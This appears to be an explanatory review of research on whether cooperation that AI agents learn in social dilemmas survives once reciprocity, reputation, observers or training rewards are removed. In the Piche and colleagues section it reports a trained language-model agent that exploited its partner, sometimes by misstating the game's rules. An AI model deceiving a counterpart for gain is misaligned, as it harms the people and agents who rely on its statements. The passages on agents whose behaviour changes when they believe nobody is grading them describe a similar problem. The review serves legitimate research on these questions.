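# Testing whether cooperation learned by AI agents persists when incentives are removed

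## Cooperation in games, and what removing an incentive means

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Arms spending by rival states and price-cutting by two competing firms are textbook cases. Game theorists have studied such games since 1950, and researchers now place AI agents in them to see whether the agents cooperate. Many learn to, usually because the situation gives them an incentive: partners reciprocate, future partners know how the agent behaved before, or training rewards cooperation directly.

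When cooperation benefits an agent during training, its behaviour there cannot show whether it would keep cooperating without that payoff. Experimenters test this by incentive removal, which means changing the situation so that cooperating no longer benefits the agent but is still possible.

### The single game

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest social dilemma. Two players each choose, at the same time and without communicating, to cooperate or defect. With one common set of payoffs, a player's own points are:

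| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| Player defects | 5 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

If the partner cooperates, the player gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the partner defects, the player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection strictly dominates cooperation because it pays more in both cases. The partner faces the same payoffs, so if both players reason this way, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S have this structure. Definitions often also require 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that two players can't do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

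The argument doesn't require predicting what the partner will do, but it does assume that the payoffs represent everything the player cares about. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, states that these games are dilemmas only under that assumption. A player who gives some weight to the partner's points is playing a different game. *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment in which people played against robots, notes that people sometimes cooperate in single games. When an agent does so, it may have misread the game, carried over a habit from another game, or been motivated by something besides its own points. Most of the difficulty in this field lies in telling these explanations apart.

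### Why repetition makes cooperation pay

Repeating a game changes the players' incentives because a partner can respond to defection in later rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces this point to the first experiment with the game, in early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The players did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, commenting on a draft of the report, pointed out that their choices in the repeated game did not show that defecting would be irrational in a game played only once.

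To see when cooperation pays, suppose that after every round the game continues with probability δ, the continuation probability. Suppose also that the partner plays a strategy known as Grim: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect forever. A player who always cooperates expects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once takes 5 and can get no more than 1 point in each later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when

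3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. At δ = 0.9 the cooperator expects 30 points and the defector 14. At δ = 0.2 the defector comes out ahead, 5.25 to 3.75.

In symbols, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). The numerator is the one-time gain from betrayal. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the amount the betrayer loses in every later round. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of experiments on people, derive the same threshold as g/(1 + g), where g is the gain from betrayal divided by R − P. With the payoffs above, g is 1, so the threshold is again 0.5.

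The 0.5 figure is a minimum, because no strategy punishes defection more harshly than Grim. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, so it stops punishing once that player cooperates again. A player can exploit this by alternating defection and cooperation, and steady cooperation does at least as well as alternating only if δ is at least 2/3.

Players may not cooperate even when δ passes the threshold. Mutual defection in every round remains an equilibrium at any δ, since neither player gains by being the only one to change strategy. In the experiments with human players that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, cooperation in the first round of the seventh repeated game averaged only about 49 percent where an equilibrium could support it, compared with 14 percent where none could. An agent that defects at δ = 0.9 may do so because it expects its partners to defect.

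### Known last rounds

If both players know the number of rounds in advance, the theoretical support for cooperation disappears. In a ten-round game, the players defect in round ten because it is a single prisoner's dilemma with no future rounds. In round nine, both know that round ten will bring defection whatever they do, so they gain nothing by cooperating and defect there too. This reasoning, called backward induction, continues back to round one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument needs only an upper limit on the number of rounds that both players know about, not an exact last round. A game that ends at random, with a fixed δ, has no such limit. *AI4GCC* (Jiralerspong and Gidel, 2023), a critique of a climate-negotiation simulation with learning agents, recommends random lengths for this reason.

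Backward induction also assumes that each player is rational, knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Relaxing this assumption slightly changes the prediction a lot. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a player thinks there is some chance that the other is playing tit for tat, both can rationally cooperate until close to the end. People don't strictly follow the theory either. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that how much people cooperate at the start varies with the parameters of the game, although backward induction predicts defection throughout. Experimenters typically see an endgame effect, in which cooperation falls as a known last round approaches.

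Cooperation in the early rounds of a fixed-length game is poor evidence of anything beyond self-interest, because a selfish player that is unsure about its partner has reason to cooperate then. Cooperation in the final round is much better evidence, because a selfish player does better by defecting there whatever it believes about its partner, provided that nobody outside the game will hear about it.

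### Two kinds of agent

A reinforcement-learning agent's policy, the rule that turns its observations into probabilities over actions, usually begins as a neural network with random weights. The learning algorithm then makes actions that led to more reward more probable. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time in a shared environment, so the behaviour of each agent's partners keeps changing while it learns. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, describe how the field has moved from games with two possible actions to sequential social dilemmas, small simulated worlds in which cooperating takes a long series of actions, such as keeping a shared river clean. To confirm that such a world is a dilemma, researchers run cooperative and defecting policies against each other many times and check the average returns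 against inequalities like those above.

These agents are useful for this test because the experimenter chose every reward they ever received. The experimenter also sets their patience through a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. In the calculation above, discounting has the same effect as a chance that the game will end. With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, an agent with γ = 0.4 has no reason to cooperate with Grim even in a game that never ends.

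But such an agent can respond only to what its inputs contain. Jiralerspong and Gidel trained one against tit for tat in an endless prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, and let it observe only the outcome of the previous round. It learned to cooperate regardless of that outcome, which makes sense against a partner that always repays cooperation. A last-round test was impossible for this agent because its inputs could not show that a round was the last.

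A language-model agent is a large language model that reads a description of a situation and answers with an action. The model has been pretrained on a vast body of human text, including a good deal about the prisoner's dilemma itself. Its developer has then shaped its behaviour through post-training, which uses example answers, human ratings and reinforcement learning. Tewolde and colleagues point out that a language model can play any game that can be described in words, so researchers can test the same model with the incentive and without it. They have to build a reinforcement-learning agent for one particular set of rules, which makes it hard to say what "the same" agent would be under different rules.

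Most language-model studies test cooperation of unknown origin. To learn whether cooperation outlasts the incentives that trained it in, researchers have to know what those incentives were, and with a commercial model outsiders generally do not. If the model cooperates in a single game, the cause could be the human examples in its pretraining text or the developer's efforts to make it helpful. If it defects, it may have learned the textbook answer. The prompt can also affect its choice. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, so the models that defected in single games were at least partly following instructions. Studies that fine-tune a language model on rewards the researchers chose test the question more directly, though the model's earlier training could still influence the results.

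### Conditional policies and dispositions

A conditional policy is a rule for cooperating only when certain cues are present, such as a partner's past cooperation or rounds still to come. A cooperative disposition is a tendency to give up some of one's own payoff to help others that holds across games and partners and does not depend on getting anything in return.

Agents that cooperate for different reasons can behave identically in training. Suppose two agents train at δ = 0.9 with partners who never defect first. Agent A cooperates as long as its partner has never defected and another round is likely. Agent B cooperates because its partner benefits. Their matches last ten rounds on average, both agents earn 3 points a round, and neither ever defects, so more data of this kind would not distinguish them. A single game with a stranger would, if it is made clear to each agent that no second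 round will follow. Agent A then defects, earning 5 if the stranger cooperates, while Agent B cooperates and earns 3 from the same stranger.

In game theory, two strategies can make the same moves throughout a game and still differ in what they would do in situations that never arise. A player using tit for tat defects only after its opponent has, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it cannot tell an unconditional cooperator from any other opponent that never defects first. Du and colleagues make a related distinction between altruistic learning agents, which have others' welfare in their reward and behave prosocially whatever the others do, and reciprocating ones, which are prosocial only towards partners who are prosocial too.

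Cooperation in one single-shot game would not prove that Agent B has a disposition to cooperate, though. The agent that Jiralerspong and Gidel trained also cooperates unconditionally, because defection never benefited it in the one game it was trained on. It may have no disposition that would carry over to another game. This is why the test uses held-out partners and games, which the agent did not encounter in training.

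### The incentives and their removal

Five incentives account for most of the cooperation that these experiments study, and each has its own manipulation.

| Incentive | Why cooperation pays | How an experimenter removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Future rounds | The same partner repays it (direct reciprocity) | Play once, announce the last round, or lower δ below the threshold |
| Reputation | Third parties learn of it and repay it (indirect reciprocity) | Hide the agent's identity or erase its record |
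| Observers | Someone who is watching can reward, punish or grade the act | Make the choice private, and make the agent aware of that |
| Partners' power to retaliate | A wronged partner can strike back or refuse to deal | Give the agent sole control, as in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say |
| Training reward | The learning algorithm reinforces cooperative acts | Keep training the agent, on its own payoff alone |

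These incentives tend to occur together. Announcing a last round removes the current partner's chance to reciprocate, but if the next partner can read the record, a selfish agent still has a reason to protect its reputation. Giving the agent sole control over the outcome does not improve the test much if the agent suspects that someone is grading it. Continued cooperation is informative only if the agent no longer gains anything by cooperating and knows this.

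A manipulation can also change more than the incentive. Lowering δ makes future rounds matter less, but it also shortens the game, which might itself affect behaviour. Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of fixed length in an experiment on people, to separate the effect of an open-ended future from that of the number of rounds.

Unlike the other four, the training reward can alter the dilemma itself. In one scheme that Du and colleagues describe, the agent's reward is (1 − β) times its own payoff plus β times the group's average. With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, defecting on a cooperator then yields 5 − 2.5β, which falls below the 3 points for mutual cooperation once β exceeds 0.8. Cooperating with a defector yields 2.5β, which exceeds the 1 point for mutual defection once β exceeds 0.4. Cooperation therefore dominates at any β above 0.8, and the agent faces no dilemma until the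 experimenter sets β to zero and continues training.

### Frozen and continued-training tests

Setting β to zero does not change the policy of an agent that has stopped learning, because reward affects the policy only through the learning algorithm. Experimenters therefore need two kinds of test.

In a frozen test, the trained agent's weights no longer change, and the experimenter measures only the agent's response to the new situation. The single game with a stranger was a frozen test, and Agent A and Agent B differed on the first move. In a continued-training test, the agent keeps learning after the incentive is removed, and the experimenter measures how cooperation decays.

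The same agent can keep cooperating when its weights are frozen and stop when it continues to learn. If Agent B goes on learning in single games, with its own points as the only reward, it will eventually try defection and earn more, and the algorithm will strengthen that choice. Almost any learner that explores will do the same, so Agent B's eventual defection reveals little about what it had learned before. The speed of the decay is more useful, provided the experimenter can compare it with something, such as the decay in a second agent with a different training history. The frozen test is the relevant one for someone who plans to deploy a model with fixed weights, while a developer who plans to train the model further on a new objective should care more about the test with continued learning.

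A language model with frozen weights can still change its play partway through a long game, because its input includes the history of the match so far. First moves and games played only once avoid this complication.

Two other procedures look similar but measure something else. Jiralerspong and Gidel suggest freezing a group of trained agents and training one newcomer against them. If the newcomer learns to earn much more than the agent it replaced, the group was open to exploitation. That does not show whether the group's own cooperation would last. Tewolde and colleagues ran replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which agents that score above average take up a growing share of the population. Cooperation can collapse in such a simulation because the cooperators die out, even if no agent changes its behaviour.

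## The view that trained cooperation is strategy and ends with the payoff

On one view, training teaches an agent when cooperation is rewarded, and nothing more. Training should normally produce something like Agent A from the previous section, which cooperates as long as its partner has a clean record and another round is likely. If the incentive disappears and the agent can tell, the cooperation should stop.

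### The argument from reinforcement

The argument begins with how a learning algorithm uses reward. Q-learning, one of the simplest, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step it makes the adjustment

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that follows, α is the step size and γ is the discount factor. Each update changes the value of one action in one situation. If the agent stores these values in a table, a thousand rewarded acts of cooperation towards a reciprocating partner do not directly raise the value of cooperating with a defector. *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (2024) gives a simple illustration, a simulated population in which Q-learners live beside players who always use tit for tat. Q-learners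 with no tit-for-tat neighbours came to prefer defection in every situation, and those with two or more came to prefer cooperation in every situation.

The next premise is that an agent gains by distinguishing games where cooperation raises its score from games where it doesn't. Suppose that nine in ten of its training matches are repeated games against Grim with a continuation probability of 0.9, and the rest are single games with a stranger who cooperates. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates everywhere averages 27.3 points a match, and one that defects everywhere averages 13.1. An agent that defects only in the single games averages 27.5, the highest reward of the three.

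Its advantage over the unconditional cooperator is only 0.2 points, less than 1 percent, and a learner might take a long time to find it. This is the reason for the last premise, that more training and better perception sharpen the distinction. Better perception lets the agent tell the two kinds of match apart, and more training gives a small advantage time to have an effect.

### Cooperation that varied with scarcity

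*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) supplied some of the founding evidence for this view. In its game Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. Either can fire a beam, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Hitting the other player earns no points, but removing them leaves all the apples to the shooter until they return. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit player stayed out, and trained agents separately at each setting for 40 million steps. The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of values, and each treated the other as part of the environment.

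Agents trained where apples were scarce, or where a hit removed the rival for a long time, fired much more often than agents trained where apples were plentiful. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal, and a capture earns a larger reward if both are close by. The wolves hunted together more often when the researchers raised the bonus for joint captures or widened the area that counted as close.

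In both games the amount of cooperation varied with the payoff, as the reinforcement argument implies. But Leibo and colleagues trained each policy in its own environment, so they showed only that different incentives produce different agents, not that one agent changes its behaviour when its incentives change. The peaceful agents also sacrificed nothing, because an agent gains nothing by removing its rival when apples grow back faster than it can pick them.

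The same experiments complicate the premise about capability. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but less inclined to hunt alone in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Extra capacity helped agents learn the more complex rewarding behaviour, which in Wolfpack was cooperation. Agents that discounted the future less defected more in both games, even though patience supports cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival brings a reward only later.

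### Learning to influence a partner's learning

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating benefits an agent only if its partner reciprocates, and a partner that is still learning may not. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on this game with a discount factor of 0.96. Each agent received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one defected, it received 0 and its partner −3. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Independent learners adjusted these probabilities to raise their own return, assuming the partner's policy stayed the same. Over 50 runs, they typically learned to defect in every situation and averaged −1.98 a round.

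Future rounds carried enough weight to sustain cooperation, because with these payoffs the threshold from the previous section is again 0.5, well below 0.96. But a randomly initialised partner does not reliably reciprocate cooperation, and defecting against it earns exactly 1 point more in each round whatever it does. Both agents can therefore learn to defect before either starts to reciprocate reliably.

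Foerster and colleagues' method, known as LOLA, has each agent take its partner's next learning step into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, and V₁ the first agent's expected return. An independent learner increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent increases

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step the partner will take to improve its own return. That step depends on θ₁, because what the partner learns depends on how the first agent treats it. The first agent can therefore adopt a policy that teaches its partner to cooperate. Tit for tat is such a policy, and pairs of LOLA agents played in accordance with it 81 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for independent learners. They averaged −1.06 a round.

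The method also worked in the Coin Game, where an agent earns 1 point for taking any coin, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin is that other agent's colour. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80 percent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour.

Foerster and colleagues describe LOLA agents as learning to cooperate "out of self-interest", and the training objective supports this description because it uses the partner's return only to predict what the partner will learn. In the prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each per round, but when a LOLA agent met an independent learner, it earned −1.28 and its partner −1.54. The same learning rule that produced cooperation between two LOLA agents let one earn more than a partner that could not influence it in the same way.

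### What later work has added

Independent learners sometimes learn to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that a Q-learner playing against a copy of itself can move from constant defection to Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates after both players made the same move and defects otherwise. The agent must start with optimistic estimates of what cooperation will earn. As it keeps defecting, its estimate for defection falls below its estimate for cooperation, so it tries cooperating.

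The proof also requires γ to exceed (T − R)/(R − P), because Pavlov punishes a betrayal for only one round. This ratio is 1 both with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and with the LOLA payoffs, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. The theorem and the LOLA result therefore cover different games and do not conflict. *Learned Collusion* (2023) adds that two separate Q-learners leave mutual defection fairly often, but then cooperate only briefly.

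As *COLA* (2022) points out, each LOLA agent assumes that its partner is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without building in any such assumption. Their agents played half their matches against other learners and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies. They were not told which kind of partner they had, so each agent had to infer this from the partner's moves and adapt during the match. An agent that adapts is open to extortion, since a partner can steer it into cooperating on unequal terms. When two such agents tried to extort each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

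Cooperation disappeared when Weis and colleagues trained agents that learned their partner's identity at the start of each match. It also failed to develop in agents trained only against another learner. That fits the claim that cooperation depends on what an agent can detect, but the informed agents ended in mutual defection, which gave each of them a lower reward than mutual cooperation would have. Reward can thus fail to teach cooperation even where cooperating would benefit everyone, so saying that agents learn when cooperation is beneficial overstates what these agents learned.

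Many language models, by contrast, already cooperate before any training in games. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from several families to maximise their own payoffs in three social dilemmas. To make memorised answers less useful, they removed the name of the prisoner's dilemma and called its moves A and B. In that game, every model's rewards started above the level of mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In another game, players exchanged messages about how much they valued some coins and then proposed a split. The trained models told the truth about their valuations and then claimed all the coins.

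Piche and colleagues restored cooperation with Advantage Alignment, a method related to LOLA. It reinforces actions that help the partner after the agent has been doing well and discourages them after it has been doing badly, which amounts to training reciprocity. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents averaged 2.96 points a round with Advantage Alignment and 1.0 in every run without it. But two of eight runs with the method still ended in greedy play, and an attempt to transfer it from Qwen models to another family failed.

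The next experiment by Piche and colleagues gives the view its most direct support. They trained new agents, again on selfish reward, against partners with fixed weights. The agent paired with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, learned to take more than its share, sometimes by misstating the rules that determined who valued the coins more. Against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent learned to cooperate. The learning method and the game were the same, and the partner's willingness to punish decided the outcome. As in Gathering, though, the agents were trained separately, and neither had to switch from one behavior to the other.

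### The case for mechanisms

Some researchers conclude that designers should change the game rather than the agents' motives. Tewolde and colleagues call their approach "morality-agnostic" and want it to work even for fully optimised agents that care only about their own payoff. They object to prosocial prompts and fine-tuning because these help only if users and developers choose to apply them. They also note that independent learners tend to defect in single games, and they expect similar pressure to wear down trained prosocial behaviour as models become more capable.

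A contract illustrates this view. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose both players agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator must pay that cooperator 3 points. Defecting on a cooperator then yields 2, less than the 3 for mutual cooperation, and cooperating with a defector yields 3, more than the 1 for mutual defection. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other player does, and any payment above 2 would have the same effect.

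*Get It in Writing* (2022) applies this idea to reinforcement-learning agents. One of its test games is Cleanup, in which selfish agents eat apples and leave the unrewarded cleaning to others. An agent can propose a binding transfer of reward that depends on what the agents do, and any agent can veto it. The paper claims that such contracts mitigate social dilemmas "even among selfish agents". *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) similarly criticises solutions that rely on prosocial preferences for their limited scope, and has agents commit to giving one another a share of their future rewards. In the example game, each agent must give up more than 40 percent before cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other does.

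Language-model agents can also negotiate contract terms themselves. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied a game of bargaining and navigation in which agents who cooperate lose something early and gain only later, so whoever benefits first is tempted to break the deal. Enforced contracts led to better outcomes than ordinary trading. Contracts were also among the most effective mechanisms in the benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues.

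A designer who cannot inspect an agent's motives has reason to plan for selfish ones, so someone can prefer mechanisms without believing that all trained cooperation is strategic. Mechanisms also have limits. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four kinds they study can sustain cooperation between rational players, although those that depend on further rounds need a high enough chance of them. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under each. And if the agents are selfish, their cooperation lasts only as long as someone can enforce the contract.

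### Predictions and the weak point

If the view is right, cooperation should fall sharply at the cue that removes the incentive. An agent facing Grim for a known ten rounds should cooperate for nine and defect in the tenth. If the experimenter announces different continuation probabilities, the agent should switch between defecting and cooperating near the threshold where cooperation becomes worthwhile, and the switching point should move when the payoffs change. Removing one incentive should make no difference while another still makes cooperation worthwhile. A change that leaves the incentives alone, such as renaming the moves, should also make no difference. If cooperation drops after that kind of change, the agent is probably just brittle in unfamiliar situations.

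These predictions apply only if the agent could learn in training to tell when cooperation benefits it. Its inputs may lack the necessary cue, as they did for the agent that Jiralerspong and Gidel trained against tit for tat. Or its training may never have included a case where cooperation did not benefit it, as with Agents A and B. Du and colleagues similarly note that an agent needs to meet sufficiently diverse behaviour in training to cooperate with like-minded strangers without being exploited by others.

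Defenders of the view can reply that a capable agent will work out that cooperation no longer earns reward, even in a situation it has never met. That reply assumes the agent will look for whatever earns reward in a new situation. Reinforcement strengthens actions that earned reward in past situations, and the assumption does not follow from that. Leibo and colleagues say that their agents model only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit", as opposed to deliberation. An agent that cooperates from habit may continue after the incentive is removed, while one that plans for its own payoff would stop as soon as it noticed the change.

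## The view that trained cooperation becomes a general disposition

On a rival view, an agent rewarded often enough for cooperating acquires a cooperative disposition that carries over into situations where cooperating no longer benefits it. The best argument for this view starts from the fact, missing from the reinforcement argument, that agents make mistakes about which situation they are in.

In the training mixture from the previous section, the agent that defects only in single games outscores the one that always cooperates by just 0.2 points a match, assuming it never confuses the two kinds of game. If it mistakes a repeated game for a single one, it earns 14 points instead of 30, whereas cooperating in a single game loses it only 2. If it misreads more than about 1.4 percent of the repeated games, it does worse than the agent that always cooperates.

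### A bet on meeting again

People similarly give money to strangers in anonymous games played only once, and *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* describes travellers who tip in a restaurant they will never visit again. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, proposed that selection for reciprocity is enough to produce this generosity, because nobody can be certain that they will never meet the other person again.

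Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 3, that a repeated game continues after each round with probability 0.9, and that the partner plays tit for tat. In a repeated game, two reciprocators each net 2 points a round for ten rounds on average, or 20 in total. A player who always defects gets 3 points in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is therefore worth 17 points more in a repeated game, and it costs 1 point in a single game. If p is the probability that the game is a repeated one, cooperating pays when

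17p > 1 − p,

which means p > 1/18, or about 6 percent. A player who is 90 percent sure of never meeting the partner again should still cooperate. If only a fraction q of partners reciprocate and the rest always defect, the condition becomes pq > 1/18. With q at one half, p has to exceed about 11 percent.

Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 agents to see whether selection would favour this bet. They paired the agents at random for either a single or a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent received a noisy cue, estimated which kind of game was more likely, and then either played tit for tat or defected throughout. An inherited number determined how often an agent cooperated when a single game seemed more likely. This number started near zero and could mutate over 10,000 generations.

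In one set of runs, half the games were single and the payoffs were those of the example. Agents that believed a game was single were wrong 16 percent of the time. They evolved to cooperate in 87 percent of the games they believed were single when repeated games averaged five rounds, and in 96 percent when repeated games averaged ten. With clearer cues, the belief was wrong only 7 percent of the time, and agents still evolved to cooperate in 47 percent of these games when repeated games averaged ten rounds. Cooperating had only a small advantage there because 7 percent is barely above 1/18, which probably explains the intermediate rate.

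But cooperating was the better bet for these agents given what they knew, so a selfish agent with the same information could have done the same. Whether agents would still cooperate after an unmistakable cue that a game was single depends on how the simulation was set up. In the runs just described, an agent's belief had only two values, so it could not distinguish "probably single" from "certainly single" and would go on cooperating in a game that was obviously single. In a second set of simulations, Delton and colleagues made agents act on their beliefs and let the standard of evidence for those beliefs evolve instead. Agents then cooperated in about 60 percent of single games and defected in only 1 percent of repeated ones. This implies that they defected once the cue put the chance of repetition below roughly 8 percent, so a clear enough cue would have ended their cooperation.

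The result also depends on the strategies available. An agent could defect in the first round and, if a second round comes, cooperate from then on. Against tit for tat, it would gain 3 points in the first round, lose 1 in the second while the partner retaliates, and then net 2 a round, for an expected total of 18.3. Cooperating from the start earns 20, only 1.7 more, so the threshold rises from 6 percent to 37 percent. An unforgiving partner such as Grim would restore the lower threshold. Delton and colleagues reran their simulations with Grim and with accidental defections, and one-shot cooperation still evolved, but their agents could not choose to defect first and cooperate afterward. Zefferman, in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*, rejects the explanation and interprets the model as showing the benefits of a psychology adapted to norms.

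### Intuition and deliberation

Bear and Rand (2016), in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, modelled agents that can either act on a fixed intuitive response or deliberate first. A follow-up, Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, restates and extends the model. With probability p, two agents play a game with future consequences, where cooperating is the better choice if the partner cooperates too. Otherwise they play a one-shot dilemma. Acting on intuition carries no penalty but produces the same choice in both games. Deliberating reveals which game it is, but carries a penalty that varies at random between encounters.

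Let cooperation cost c and give the partner b. In games with a future, mutual cooperation earns each agent b − c, and if only one cooperates, both get zero. Among partners who cooperate in those games, an intuitive cooperator gains b − c there and loses c in the single dilemmas. Intuitive cooperation therefore beats intuitive defection when

p(b − c) > (1 − p)c,

which simplifies to p > c/b. With b = 4 and c = 1, cooperation is stable above p = 0.25, and selection favours it over defection from about 0.3.

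An intuitive cooperator already makes the right choice in games with a future, so deliberation helps it only in a single dilemma, where it can switch to defection and save c. Since a fraction 1 − p of encounters are single dilemmas, the agent should deliberate only when the cost of doing so is at most c(1 − p). If c is 1 and the cost of deliberating is spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent at p = 0.5 deliberates half the time and cooperates in half of the single dilemmas. At p = 0.8 it cooperates in 80 percent of them. In a population of intuitive defectors, deliberation is worthless, because cooperating with a partner who defects earns nothing even in a game with a future. Selection in this model therefore never produces agents that defect by intuition and switch to cooperation when they deliberate.

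*A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) shows that this last result depends on the assumed distribution of deliberation costs. Under other distributions, evolution can produce agents that defect by intuition and cooperate after deliberating. But these agents cooperate only when future repercussions make it advantageous, so deliberation doesn't make them more cooperative in dilemmas that are played only once.

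Bear and colleagues then modelled agents whose intuitive responses could depend on a partly accurate cue about which game they were playing. When repeated games were common enough, selection still favoured agents that ignored the cue and intuitively cooperated in every game. An agent may therefore do better by ignoring a difference it can detect, which weakens the premise that better perception will lead agents to distinguish more sharply between games. Deliberation, however, lowered cooperation in one-shot games at every setting. If trained agents resemble these agents, extra reasoning should make them less cooperative in one-shot games, and researchers can test this directly in language models.

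### Spillover in people

*Habits of Virtue* (Peysakhovich and Rand, 2016) provides the clearest evidence that such habits form within one lifetime. It reports a two-stage experiment with 96 people. In the first stage, everyone played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a series of partners. One group had payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0 and a continuation probability of 7/8, far above the threshold of 0.25 implied by those payoffs. The other had a temptation payoff of 6 and a continuation probability of 1/8, below its threshold of 0.4. Each group played about 50 rounds. The first group cooperated in roughly 71 percent of its decisions and the second in 15 percent.

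Everyone then played the same set of anonymous single games, with no feedback between decisions. Peysakhovich and Rand had given the second group a larger starting sum so that differences in earnings would not affect the results.

| Decision in the second stage | After games that favoured cooperation | After games that favoured defection |
|---|---|---|
| Share of own money given to a passive recipient (dictator game) | 22.7% | 9.5% |
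| Share of own money paid into a common pot | 39.5% | 26.2% |
| Share returned to a partner who had trusted the player | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| Share offered to a partner who could refuse the split | 38.3% | 35.0% |
| People who trusted a partner with their money | 54.6% | 46.2% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. The dictator game is the most informative, because the giver can expect nothing in return. Givers might still have inferred from the first stage that people in general were kind or unkind. Peysakhovich and Rand addressed this by recruiting 237 people online and pairing them with recipients who had taken no part in the first stage. Those with a cooperative history gave 27.4 percent and the others 16.5 percent. In a further laboratory experiment, people with a cooperative history also spent more of their own money to punish selfish players who had done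 nothing to them.

The effect appeared mainly among people who relied on intuition. After the games, participants answered three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. A cooperative history raised transfers by 16 percentage points among the 65 who missed at least one, but had no significant effect among the 31 who got all three right. This fits the model by Bear and Rand, though other evidence on intuition is mixed. Bear and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis in which prompting people to rely on intuition raised cooperation in single dilemmas, but *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* notes failed replications, and *Rethinking spontaneous giving* found that extreme time pressure made people more selfish. The main result of Peysakhovich and Rand does not depend on resolving this disagreement, because they randomly assigned participants to the two histories.

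Their experiment has other limits. No group skipped the first stage, so the cooperative games may have raised generosity, the other games may have lowered it, or both. The first stage also lasted less than 20 minutes, and everyone came to it with a lifetime of social experience. The second stage resembled a frozen test of an AI agent, since players got no feedback to learn from. Peysakhovich and Rand also describe two earlier studies that resembled continued training, in which people kept playing after the researchers changed the game so that it no longer supported cooperation. Cooperation was higher in the first decision after the change than in later ones, and it fell quickly to a very low level.

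### Putting the disposition into the reward

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have produced cooperative agents more directly, by adding concern for others to the reward. Edward Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took their formula from behavioural economics. For two players with rewards r₁ and r₂, the first player's adjusted reward is

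r₁ − α max(r₂ − r₁, 0) − β max(r₁ − r₂, 0).

The α term penalises the agent for having less than the other player, and the β term for having more. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting on a cooperator yields 5 − 5β, which is below the 3 points for mutual cooperation when β exceeds 0.4. Cooperating with a defector yields −5α, which is worse than the 1 point for mutual defection. An agent with this prosocial reward should therefore follow a conditional policy, cooperating with cooperators and defecting on defectors.

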